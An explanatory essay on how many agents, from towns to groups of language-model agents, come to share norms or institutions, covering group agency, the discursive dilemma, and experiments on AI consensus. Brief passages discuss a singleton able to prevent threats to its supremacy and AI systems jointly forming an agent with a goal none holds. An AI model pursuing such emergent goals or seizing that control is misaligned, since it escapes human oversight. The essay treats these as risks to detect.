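# How growing numbers of agents could come to share one ethics or one set of institutions

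## What does it mean for many agents to unify?

Separate agents unify when they come to follow common values, rules or ways of making decisions. The thirteen American states did this when they replaced a loose league with a federal government in 1789, and rival shipping firms do it when they settle on one size of container. Philosophers, political scientists, economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers all write about unification, but they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

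### The basic terms

An agent is anything whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as pursuing goals. If we assume that a neighbour who leaves the house at dawn with a fishing rod wants fish, we can predict much of his morning. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), a paper on the goals that AI systems should serve, counts organisations and governments as agents in this sense. The philosopher Christian List gives a more exact definition in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. For example, a person who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen walks there to get it. Animals, robots and companies can meet these conditions too.

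An aggregate is a set of agents who affect one another, whether or not they act together. Pedestrians on a busy pavement form an aggregate. Each steps around the others, but nobody explains the crowd's movements by attributing a goal to the crowd.

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow because they expect others to follow it. Setman and Kelly (2020) give the example of how close to stand to someone in conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, a norm requires that people prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will. A norm can therefore collapse even if no one's preferences change, because people stop believing that others will follow it.

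An institution is a lasting set of rules for how its members deal with one another, along with some means of applying them. A public library, for example, has loan periods, a scale of fines and a desk that records loans, all of which outlast any particular librarian.

A federation is a union in which a common government and member governments each have the final say on some matters. In Canada, for example, the province of Ontario runs its schools and the national government runs the army. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva, 2023) treats this split of final authority as the minimum for federalism. A constitution typically protects the split, so neither level can change it alone (*Federalism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003). In a unitary state, the central legislature can usually take back any powers it has handed down. A confederation is looser than a federation.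 Its members may typically leave, they can veto many decisions, and the centre's decisions bind member governments but not citizens directly.

A group agent is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as one agent with its own goals. For example, customers can predict that a supermarket chain will cut prices when a rival opens across the road, without knowing who the chain's directors are. Such a group needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns the members' preferences, judgements or goals into those of the group. Friends who vote on where to eat use one, although a single vote does not make them a group agent.

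The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), this agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. Nobody has lived in a singleton, but a remote island with one council and no visiting ships is a small model of one. The island has to be isolated because Bostrom would not count even a world government as a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. He does count a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine, and he thinks it more likely than not that some singleton will eventually form.

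Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions are so stable that they are very unlikely to change for a very long time. Railway gauge, the width of the track, is a mild case, since switching is very expensive once a country has built its lines and trains to one gauge. *What is lock-in?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares several definitions. Stafforini and Vandermerwe's definition allows any property of the world to be locked in, which could include railway gauge. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition excludes railway gauge because it covers only the unchanging values of a singleton built on artificial general intelligence.

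### Ten towns on a river

Suppose ten towns fish the same river. The stock replaces 1,000 tonnes of fish a year, so the towns together can take that much indefinitely. But each would like to take 150 tonnes, or 1,500 in total. Seven towns earn their living from selling fish. Two earn theirs from visitors who come to see the river full of fish, and one holds the spring run sacred and wants no nets in the water during it.

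An equal limit would give each town 100 tonnes. Suppose every tonne above the limit reduces the river's later catch by two tonnes, and all ten towns share this loss equally. A town that takes one extra tonne gains a tonne now and loses 0.2 of a tonne later. This net gain of 0.8 tonnes gives each town a reason to exceed the limit. But if all ten take their extra 50 tonnes, each town gains 50 now and loses 100 later, which leaves them all worse off.

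### Convergence, compromise and domination

The towns could end up with one fishing policy in three ways. In convergence, they come to hold the same values. In compromise, they keep different values but accept a common plan or rule. In domination, one town imposes its values on the rest. People often confuse the three because the result, ten towns fishing by one rule, can look the same.

Agents can converge without a common plan. Imagine that all ten towns come to want the fish stock to recover for its own sake. A closed month would achieve this, but only if every town closes in the same month, because the fish swim from one stretch to the next. If five towns close in April and five in May, the stock keeps falling. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), from Forethought, an organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, allows for this: nearly everyone could act on the same moral view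 and society could still fail to bring about what that view recommends. It also matters what the members share. If all ten towns believe in putting one's own town first, they share a maxim that sets them against one another.

People often compromise in ordinary bargaining without converging on the same values. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about littering, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter. Neither has changed their mind about what matters most. Similarly, the fish-selling towns on the river could keep their nets out of the water during the sacred weeks in return for a higher limit in autumn. Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on organisations, distinguished compromise from "integration", a solution in which both desires find a place and neither side sacrifices anything. She thought that only integration lasts.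 The distinction comes from her essay "Constructive Conflict", which a book review in Harmony (2012) quotes. Here, "compromise" covers both, because the parties can keep their original values in either case.

Domination needs neither agreement nor shared values. The largest town buys armed boats, limits the other nine to 60 tonnes each and takes the remaining 460 for itself. The total is exactly 1,000 tonnes, so the river is safe, but the other nine towns resent the limits they obey.

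Threats blur the line between domination and compromise. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, and she credibly commits to mistreating them unless he hands over some of his resources. Bob may sign an agreement that looks like a fair bargain. According to Forethought, the difference is that both parties to an ordinary trade can agree it left the world no worse, whereas Bob is likely to think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved, whether or not he gives in.

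Submission can also turn into agreement, or something close to it, over time. Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the United States government put the Church under intense pressure to end it. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. An observer who sees everyone following one rule therefore cannot tell from their conduct alone whether they agree with it or merely submit, or whether their submission will lead their grandchildren to agree.

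### Degrees of unity

Unified groups also differ in how closely their members are bound. There are four degrees, from loose to tight, depending on how much decision-making passes from the members to the group.

The loosest form of unification is coordination on a convention. Boats going upstream keep to the right bank, boats coming down keep to the left, and no helmsman gains by doing otherwise. A month closed to fishing works the same way among towns that all want the stock to recover. The catch limit is harder to maintain, because a town gains 0.8 of a tonne from every extra tonne it lands. A norm may still hold if fishermen are content to keep the limit as long as their neighbours do, but it starts to fail once they see signs of cheating, such as their neighbours' boats out at night.

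Enforced rules come next. The towns sign a treaty, hire wardens to weigh the catch and fine any town that goes over the limit. If the wardens catch every breach, a fine worth more than 0.8 of a tonne for each extra tonne removes the temptation. If they catch half, the fine has to exceed 1.6 tonnes. The treaty and its wardens are an institution, but each town still decides whether to stay in the treaty, and nobody can change the limit without the consent of all ten.

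With a common government of limited powers, that consent is no longer necessary. Residents elect a river council that has the final say on fishing, while each town keeps the final say on its schools and markets. The council's fishing limits bind every fisherman directly, and no town can rewrite the charter alone. The American states moved in this direction between 1781 and 1789. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their first common centre was too weak to enforce law, provide defence or secure trade between the states. A stronger centre has a drawback for the river towns, because seven towns that sell fish can now outvote the town that holds the spring run sacred.

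In the tightest kind of union, the group is itself an agent with its own goals. A river authority, for example, counts the fish, aims for a larger stock and acts on its counts by building a hatchery, moving boats from one town's stretch to another's and bargaining with the port at the river mouth. Someone who knows its aim and its latest figures can predict its next move without asking what any town wants, even if the towns disagree. List argues that deep disagreement among members does not count against a group's agency as long as treating the group as an agent remains indispensable for explaining what it does.

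Groups need not go through these degrees in order. A company can be a group agent from its first year without ever having been a federation, and a federal state can be both a federation and a group agent. Scholars also disagree about where group agency begins. List holds that villagers who cooperate to provide a public good remain separate agents, however well they cooperate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribe agency to a group whenever treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Their intuitive candidates include a leaderless jazz ensemble, a school of fish avoiding a predator, and even a market whose buyers and sellers want different things. Ten towns that faithfully keep a fishing treaty resemble List's villagers, but they might count as one agent by the predictive test.

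### Why numbers matter

Each of n agents can pair with n−1 others, and n(n−1) counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs. Ten towns make 45 pairs. A thousand towns make 499,500, which is 11,100 times as many pairs for 100 times as many towns. If every pair had to settle its own fishing agreement, there would soon be too many to negotiate, whereas a single council would need only one link to each town, or a thousand links for a thousand towns. Towns can also form larger alliances. Ten towns can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and any group smaller than all ten could make a side deal against the rest.

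Unanimous consent becomes harder too. If each town independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, ten towns all accept it about 90 per cent of the time. A thousand towns all accept it about once in 23,000 attempts. Real towns influence one another, so the true odds would differ, but a single refusal blocks unanimous agreement, and every new member is another possible refusal.

The temptation to exceed the limit also grows with the number of towns. Taking an extra tonne still causes a two-tonne loss later, but the town that takes it bears only 0.002 of a tonne of that loss when there are a thousand towns, compared with 0.2 when there were ten. A town alone on the river would bear the whole loss, so it would not take the extra tonne.

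### The two stakes

If the towns fail to coordinate, they can empty the river even though they all see it happening. Bostrom lists larger problems of this kind that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when no war follows. Rival groups racing to colonise space could burn up the resources they are racing for. A state that gained a decisive technological lead could use it to harm everyone else. Competition could also push the evolution of intelligent life in directions nobody would choose, and a singleton could deliberately change those evolutionary pressures.

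The opposite danger is that a union goes wrong and nobody can correct it. Today, a badly run state's neighbours may overtake it or intervene in it, some of its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to a better example across the border. Bostrom observes that a bad singleton would have none of these protections, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the risk. On the river, separate towns that fish under different rules can compare their catches and copy whichever rule works. If a single council sets the limit too high for every stretch, the towns have no other rule to compare it with. If the council's charter also forbids amendment, the towns may recognise the mistake but have no lawful way to lower the limit.

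## When does a group count as a single agent?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that some groups are agents over and above the people who compose them. Such a group has its own beliefs and goals and can act on them, as a person can. On their view, when a newspaper reports that a company wants to enter the Indian market, or that a church regrets a decision, the report is sometimes literally true, and not just shorthand for what the directors or the bishops want.

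List defends this view in two steps. First, social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. Economists model a firm as maximising profit, for example, and scholars of international relations often model the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War as two players in a game. Second, if nobody can explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Physicists believe in gravity for the same kind of reason. The reason is only provisional because we might find a better theory that explains the same behaviour without group agents.

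If groups have beliefs, they usually get them from their members. It is surprisingly hard to do this without the group contradicting itself.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the river authority has three wardens, who decide everything by majority vote. Under its charter, it must close the river to nets for a month if and only if the fish stock is falling (claim p) and a closed month would add fish to the river (claim q). The wardens vote as follows.

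| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warden 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Warden 2 | yes | no | no |
| Warden 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each warden's answers are consistent. Warden 1 accepts both claims and therefore their conjunction, "p and q". The other two each doubt one claim, so they reject the conjunction. But the authority accepts p, accepts q and denies that both are true. This happens because different pairs of wardens form the majorities for p and for q, and only Warden 1 belongs to both pairs. If each warden picked one of the four possible combinations of answers at random, the authority would contradict itself in this way in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 per cent.

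Suppose a defendant is liable only if a valid contract existed and his conduct breached it. One judge doubts only the contract, another doubts only the breach, and the third accepts both. The defendant goes free by two votes to one if the judges vote on liability, but he loses if they vote on the two grounds separately, because each ground has a majority. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts.

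A group can run into the dilemma even if it votes on one question at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September its members vote on whether to cut other spending. Unless the party is willing to borrow, it must either make the cuts or go back on an earlier vote, whatever the majority thinks in September.

### Why a different voting rule does not help

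List and Pettit proved that the problem also arises under other rules besides majority voting. They considered a group of two or more people who judge p, q, "p and q" and the denial of "p and q", and set three conditions for an aggregation rule. Universal domain requires the rule to work for any set of votes, as long as each member's own judgements are rational. Anonymity requires it to give every member's judgements the same weight. Systematicity requires it to treat every proposition alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same verdict.

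The group's judgements must also be rational. This means that the group takes a position on every question (completeness), never accepts both a claim and its denial (consistency), and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted (deductive closure). The theorem is that no aggregation rule can satisfy all of these requirements.

The three wardens show why. Two of them accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". A rule that ignores who voted and what the vote was about must treat these results alike, so the authority must accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, its acceptance of p and of q commits it to "p and q", but it has also accepted the denial of that. If it accepts none of the three, it must accept "p and q" to have a position on that question, because it has rejected the denial. But "p and q" implies p, which it has also rejected. The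 proof extends to larger odd-numbered groups by adding pairs of members whose votes cancel out, and in even-numbered groups a tie is enough to cause the contradiction.

List and Pettit compare their result with Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about combining people's rankings of options. Their own theorem does not show how often real groups contradict themselves. A rule that meets the three conditions may give rational results for years, but there is always some set of votes for which it fails.

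### What premise-based voting costs

The wardens can avoid the contradiction by voting only on p and q and deducing the rest. They accept p and they accept q, so the authority accepts "p and q" and closes the river. Premise-based voting always gives consistent results when the premises are logically independent, because then no combination of verdicts on them can be contradictory. It violates systematicity, since votes decide the premises but not the conclusion.

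The drawback is that the authority overrules two of its three wardens on whether the case for closing the river holds. It could even overrule all of them. List and Pettit describe three employees who own a company together and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and so opposes the sacrifice. But each claim passes by two votes to one, so under premise-based voting the company makes the sacrifice anyway.

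The members must also agree on which claims are the premises. A member might find it easier to judge "p and q" directly, perhaps because closing the river for a month worked under similar conditions last year, and then revise their view of p or q to fit. If the wardens settle "p and q" first, the river stays open and the authority has to give up p or q. Whoever chooses the premises can therefore choose the outcome without changing anyone's vote.

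The group could avoid this problem in other ways, but each has a drawback. It could adopt one person's judgements as its own, which gives up anonymity. Or it could accept a claim only if a large enough supermajority agrees. With three questions, that means more than two thirds of the members. Three wardens would have to be unanimous, and in this case they would leave all three questions open.

A group with an odd number of members can also vote by simple majority without contradiction if the members can stand in a row so that, for every claim, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents are at the other. The majority's judgements are then the same as those of the person in the middle, so they are consistent because that person is consistent. The three wardens cannot form such a row, and discussion is not guaranteed to move a group's members into one.

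List treats the gap between members and group as part of the case for group agency. The employees' judgements, taken together, still determine the company's. But an observer can't work out the company's view of the pay sacrifice from the employees' views of it alone, since all three oppose it. To predict what the company will do, the observer has to know how it reasons from its premises.

### A test based on prediction

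While List and Pettit start with what goes on inside a group, Jørgensen and colleagues start with its outward behaviour. They treat a group as a collective agent to the degree that a simpler model, which replaces the members with one goal-directed agent, predicts how the group's behaviour changes when an intervention alters its circumstances.

The test uses two mathematical tools, the first of which is the causal game. A causal model lists a set of variables and gives a rule for how each depends on others, so a researcher can work out what would happen if someone directly changed one of them. A causal game adds agents, who choose actions to serve their own goals and may choose differently when the rest of the model changes.

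The second tool is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple model is faithful to a detailed one. Suppose a detailed model of a river town follows each of its 200 fishermen, while a simple model treats the town as one agent that wants income from fish. A researcher raises the licence fee by a tenth. In the detailed model, she lets every fisherman react and adds up the catch. In the simple model, she translates the fee into a higher cost for the town and calculates the town's best catch. If the two catches match for this and every other change she wants to study, the simple model is a valid abstraction. If they nearly match, it is an approximate abstraction, and the size of the error measures how far the town is from acting as one agent.

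### A whole that pursues what its parts do not

Jørgensen and colleagues apply the test to actor–critic systems, a common design in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding them for good results. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

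Suppose a program has two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that uses those predictions to choose where to cast a net. The program has a 20 per cent chance of meeting a shoal upstream and an 80 per cent chance downstream. It earns a reward 90 per cent of the time when it meets a shoal and 10 per cent of the time when it does not. An accurate critic predicts a 26 per cent chance of reward upstream and a 74 per cent chance downstream, so the actor casts downstream. If the owners then reverse the rewards because they want to avoid shoals, the critic's predictions swap and the actor casts upstream. An observer who treated the whole program as one agent seeking reward would have predicted both choices without knowing that it had two parts.

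Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested this one-agent model in 2023 but did not show why it was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that it is a valid abstraction for a one-step decision. Their result explains why the program as a whole plainly seemed to have an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though a standard method for finding an agent's incentives had suggested that neither part had one. The proof assumes that both parts do their jobs perfectly. If the critic's predictions were wrong, the actor would act on them, and the program might no longer behave as if it wanted the reward.

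Conversely, agents with the same goal can fail to form a collective agent. Suppose two towns on the river both want as many fish as possible. If both close in April, the river gains 1,000 fish. If both close in May, it gains 2,000. If they choose different months, it gains none. Once both towns close in April, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may keep closing in April for years. A single agent in charge of both towns would choose May. The one-agent model therefore gives the wrong prediction, as Jørgensen and colleagues show with a game of the same form. But if each town assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose May, and the pair behaves as one agent. So whether two agents form a larger one can depend on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want.

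### Five countries and three ways to vote

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured collective agency in a computer simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The first term is the benefit of polluting at home, the second reduces that benefit as pollution rises, and the third is the harm from the world's pollution. Each country's best choice depends on Q, so the countries respond to one another until none has a reason to change.

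The researchers then reduced citizens' appetite for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and recorded the new pollution levels. They tried to predict these levels with a model that had only five agents, one for each country, whose goals had the same mathematical form as the citizens' goals. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to map changes in the citizens' preferences to changes in the countries' goals. They then tested the model on 500 new cases and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution.

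They repeated this for three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report how much they would gain or lose from pollution, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit. Payments between citizens and the state make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. Under median voting, the country chooses the level at which as many citizens want more pollution as want less. Under random dictatorship, each country picks one citizen by lottery and adopts the level that citizen prefers.

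| Voting rule | Error of the five-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The first result is mainly a check on the method. Adding up the citizens' formulas gives a formula of the same kind for the country, so under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting each country is exactly one agent by construction. The remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting is a better test because the mathematics doesn't guarantee that a country will behave like one agent, and the model still removed most of the error. But the simulated citizens all had goals of the same form, with values drawn from the same modest ranges. Real electorates may be much harder to summarise, and the researchers present the simulation as a proof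 of concept.

Random dictatorship fails because the country's goal depends on who wins the lottery. The country pursues one person's goal perfectly well after each draw, but the next winner may want much more pollution, and the model's input includes only how the citizens' preferences have changed, not who won. The baseline's error under this rule is nearly four times its error under the other two, which suggests that the lottery moves pollution far more than the interventions do. The network may also have fitted some of the lottery's randomness in its training examples as if it were an effect of the interventions, which would explain why it did worse than a prediction of no change. A country with the same dictator every time would be easy to model as one agent, because its goal would always be that person's.

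### Is prediction too easy a test?

A critic could object that anything passes this test if the observer may choose any goal. For example, someone could call a boulder an agent that values every outcome equally, and then anything it did would be a perfect choice. Jørgensen and colleagues accept that such a goal fits any behaviour, but reply that a model based on it makes no informative predictions.

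They therefore define a "non-trivial" agent, which must also change its way of acting in at least two different circumstances. This excludes the boulder but does not fully exclude the constant goal. A committee that changed its policy at random whenever its circumstances changed would still meet the definition, because an agent indifferent to every outcome has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The critic is better answered by the kind of test used in the simulation, where the model had to attribute a definite goal to each country and then predict cases it had not seen.

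The definition does let the researchers prove when a larger agent cannot emerge. If the parts of a group never change their way of acting when something else in the system changes, the group is not a non-trivial agent. For example, each gate in a row of sluice gates might open when the water reaches two metres. The gates react to the water, but they keep to the same rule even if opening them starts to flood the town. Together they are not an agent with the goal of keeping the town dry, however many gates the town installs.

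The proof also requires that every change possible in the simple model correspond to some change in the detailed one, and that the simple model keep all the distinctions in the information on which the group acts. Suppose the simple model breaks the second condition by recording the water only as "high" or "low", with "high" meaning anything above one and a half metres. In a wetter year, more of the "high" readings will be above two metres, so the gates will open at "high" water more often. Their policy will appear to have changed, although their rule is the same.

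### What List and Pettit require beyond prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour we can usefully and extensively predict by treating it as an agent is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues take a similar approach, although they do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency. List disagrees with Dennett and holds that successful prediction is good evidence of agency but is not what makes something an agent. To be an agent, a group must really have beliefs and goals, and it must act because of them.

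The two approaches can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same group. Suppose the river authority closes the river whenever the stock falls and a closed month would help, but its published findings contradict one another. An observer could predict its closures perfectly by treating it as one agent that wants more fish. List and Pettit would still find something wrong, because a group often has to justify its decisions to its members and outsiders, and it cannot do that with contradictory findings. The pollution simulation could not reveal this kind of failure, because each country voted on a single number and the discursive dilemma arises when a group has to answer several connected questions.

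The choice between the approaches depends partly on what we want to know. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with a goal that none of them has. Detecting that danger requires predicting what the systems will do, and a test that ignores their inner workings is useful because those workings may be hard to read. Blaming a group requires more than predicting its behaviour. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. Pettit argues that the company itself should have answered for it. List agrees that companies can bear responsibility, but only if they can make moral judgements as well as pursue goals, and predicting a company's behaviour accurately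 does not show that it can make such judgements.

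## How far can shared norms spread without a central authority?

A group can settle on a convention without anyone proposing it to the whole group. Suppose ten boats use a river and six of them keep to the right bank. Now and then a random skipper meets another boat and switches to its side if the two differ. Eventually all ten boats will keep to the same side, and none will switch after that because there is no other habit left to copy.

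This process doesn't tend to increase the majority. While six of the ten boats keep right, skippers copy a boat on the right about six times in ten, so the split changes only by chance and stays the same on average. Eventually, either all the boats keep right or all keep left. Since the average share never changes, they must all end up on the right in 60 per cent of cases and on the left in the other 40.

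In what physicists call the voter model, each agent copies a single neighbour. Researchers often model social norms in the same way as opinions, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues note in *Opinion dynamics* (2026), so results about one may carry over to the other. But agents may also consider the whole group. If they favour the majority more than in proportion to its size, they will agree sooner, and chance will matter less.

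### The pull of the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, measured this pull in groups of AI agents. Each agent ran on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Half the agents started with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current opinions, and asked which opinion it would support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and received no reward for agreeing.

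The researchers chose meaningless letters because the models were strongly biased toward "yes" over "no". A slight bias remained even with letters, so the researchers swapped the two names at random between steps to cancel it out.

The group's average opinion, m, is the number of agents who support k minus the number who support z, divided by the total. If 35 of 50 agents support k, then m = (35 − 15)/50 = 0.4. The probability that an agent chooses k was close to

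P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is zero, agents choose either option with equal probability. The formula fitted every model the researchers tried except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against narrow majorities.

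To see why β = 1 is a threshold, suppose 35 of the 50 agents (70 per cent) support k. If β is 1, the next agent chooses k with a probability of 69 per cent, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 2, the probability is 83 per cent, so the majority tends to grow.

The general argument is short. An agent who updates its opinion chooses k (+1) with probability P and z (−1) with probability 1 − P, so its average new opinion is 2P − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group stops drifting when this matches the opinion it already has:

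m* = tanh(βm*).

An even split, m* = 0, always satisfies this equation. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm. If β is below 1, βm is smaller than m, so every majority fades and the group stays near an even split. If β is above 1, a small majority grows until the S-curve flattens, and the group settles at a new value of m*. For example, if β is 1.5, m* is about 0.86, so 93 per cent of the agents hold one opinion and 7 per cent the other. The same equation describes a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest and β rises as the metal gets colder.

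### From a majority to unanimity

De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as coordinated only if every agent held the same opinion, which takes a stronger pull in a larger group. But a convention that 93 per cent of agents follow might be good enough for many purposes.

Suppose nearly everyone supports k, so m is close to 1. An agent who updates still chooses z with probability 1/(1 + e^(2β)), or roughly e^(−2β). A group of N agents therefore contains about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number falls to one when β = ½ ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating how far the group's opinion fluctuates around m*.

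The threshold for β is 1.96 for 50 agents and 3.45 for 1,000. Suppose β is 2, so each agent dissents about 2 per cent of the time. A group of 50 then has one dissenter on average. If the agents dissent independently, all 50 agree about a third of the time, so the group soon reaches unanimity. A group of 1,000 has about 20 dissenters on average, and the chance that all 1,000 agree at once is around one in a billion. In general, the time a group needs to agree grows only with the logarithm of its size if β is above the threshold, but exponentially if β is below it.

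The β a group needs for unanimity rises slowly, by only 0.35 each time the group doubles in size. The larger problem was that for most models, β fell as the group grew. The critical group size is the point at which β drops to the level needed for unanimity. Above that size, unanimity becomes practically unattainable.

### Group sizes from thirty to a thousand

With 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. Llama 3 70B agents moved clearly towards agreement but did not fully reach it in the time allowed, which was about ten chances to update per agent.

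De Marzo and colleagues also let groups break up. They gave 150 Llama 3 agents time to agree and split them by opinion if they failed. They repeated this with each fragment until it had stayed together twice in a row. The large group kept splitting, but the small fragments stayed together, and one with 25 agents agreed quickly.

| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
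| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 |

The researchers could give only a lower limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's critical group size because they tested no group larger than 1,000. They timed GPT-4 Turbo at that size in a single run. All four models date from 2024, so these sizes are weak evidence of what current models can do. Critical group size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and that trend may matter more than the individual sizes.

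De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, a limit on the size of informal human groups. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar derived it from primates, among which species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Extending that trend to humans gives a limit of between 100 and 300 people, and De Marzo and colleagues use 200. By this measure, GPT-4 Turbo agents can agree in groups five times larger than people can.

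Critics of Dunbar's number doubt any single figure, because extrapolating from monkeys and apes gives a very wide range of values for humans. Another weakness of the comparison with AI agents is that Dunbar's number concerns how many relationships a person can maintain, while these agents had no relationships and only read a list and picked a letter. A thousand strangers in a stadium could probably do something similar if each could see which colour of card most of the crowd was holding up. Human societies have also grown far beyond 200 people with the help of hierarchy and formal institutions.

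### What happens to a weak majority in a long list

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the experiment with six models, some much newer. When three quarters of a group held one opinion, the agents followed it however long the list was. When the majority was slight, some models followed it less reliably as the list grew. Itkin concludes that a finite critical group size reflects how well a model can detect a slight majority.

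The newer models did better. Itkin found no critical size for Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, which counted perfectly, or for DeepSeek-chat, whose β stayed at about 1.9. The critical size was about 900 for GPT-4o and about 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B.

These numbers are not comparable with those of De Marzo and colleagues. Itkin uses a threshold of β = 1, above which a group can sustain a majority, while they use ½ ln N, above which it can become unanimous. This is one reason GPT-4o can have a critical size of 80 in one paper and 900 in the other. Itkin also warns that his method overestimates β in small groups.

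DeepSeek-chat shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. If the formula for P(m) held exactly, a β of 1.9 would leave nearly 3 per cent of agents dissenting, and only groups of up to about 45 could easily become unanimous. But Itkin measured how agents respond to slight majorities, and he also reports that they follow a large majority every time. If so, the last dissenters will join the majority, and much larger groups can agree.

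To test his explanation, Itkin gave GPT-4o the count of each opinion along with the list. Its β then stopped falling as the group grew, so the critical size disappeared. This is good evidence that the difficulty lies somewhere between reading the list and acting on it, but it is less clear that the difficulty is perceptual. De Marzo and colleagues found that longer lists made no major difference in simple counting tasks, and they attribute the fall in β to the social side of the task. In one of Itkin's checks, GPT-4o also handled long lists well when he asked only which opinion was more common. Perhaps the model can find the majority when asked, but does not always do so before choosing a side.

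Whatever the exact cause, the remedy took very little intervention. On Itkin's evidence, a clerk with no power over any skipper might remove the limit on size just by counting the boats on each side of the river and posting the total on a board.

### Agreement one pair at a time

If long lists cause the trouble, agents who meet only one partner at a time should be able to agree in much larger groups. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested such agents with a naming game. At each step, two random agents each chose a name from the same ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could remember its last five games, but the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a larger population, so it had no reason to consider what the other agents were doing.

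Populations of 24 agents agreed on a single name within 15 rounds with three of the four models, and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. A round contains as many games as there are agents. Populations of 200 also agreed, in a similar number of rounds, and so did agents choosing among 26 names.

In the standard mathematical version of the naming game, larger populations take longer to agree. According to *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), if any agent can meet any other, the number of games needed grows as N^(3/2), where N is the population size. A population 100 times larger therefore needs 1,000 times as many games, or ten times as many per agent. Language models seem to agree faster. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the standard version took a median of 2,076 games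 to reach agreement. Every language model that agreed was between about 2 and 28 times as fast, although one small model failed to agree in one of its three runs.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied much larger populations in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of recent games, then simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. This took far less computation than running the model each time. Nearly all the simulated populations agreed on a word, including some with around 10,000 agents. Among the exceptions, large populations of Llama agents could remain divided when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

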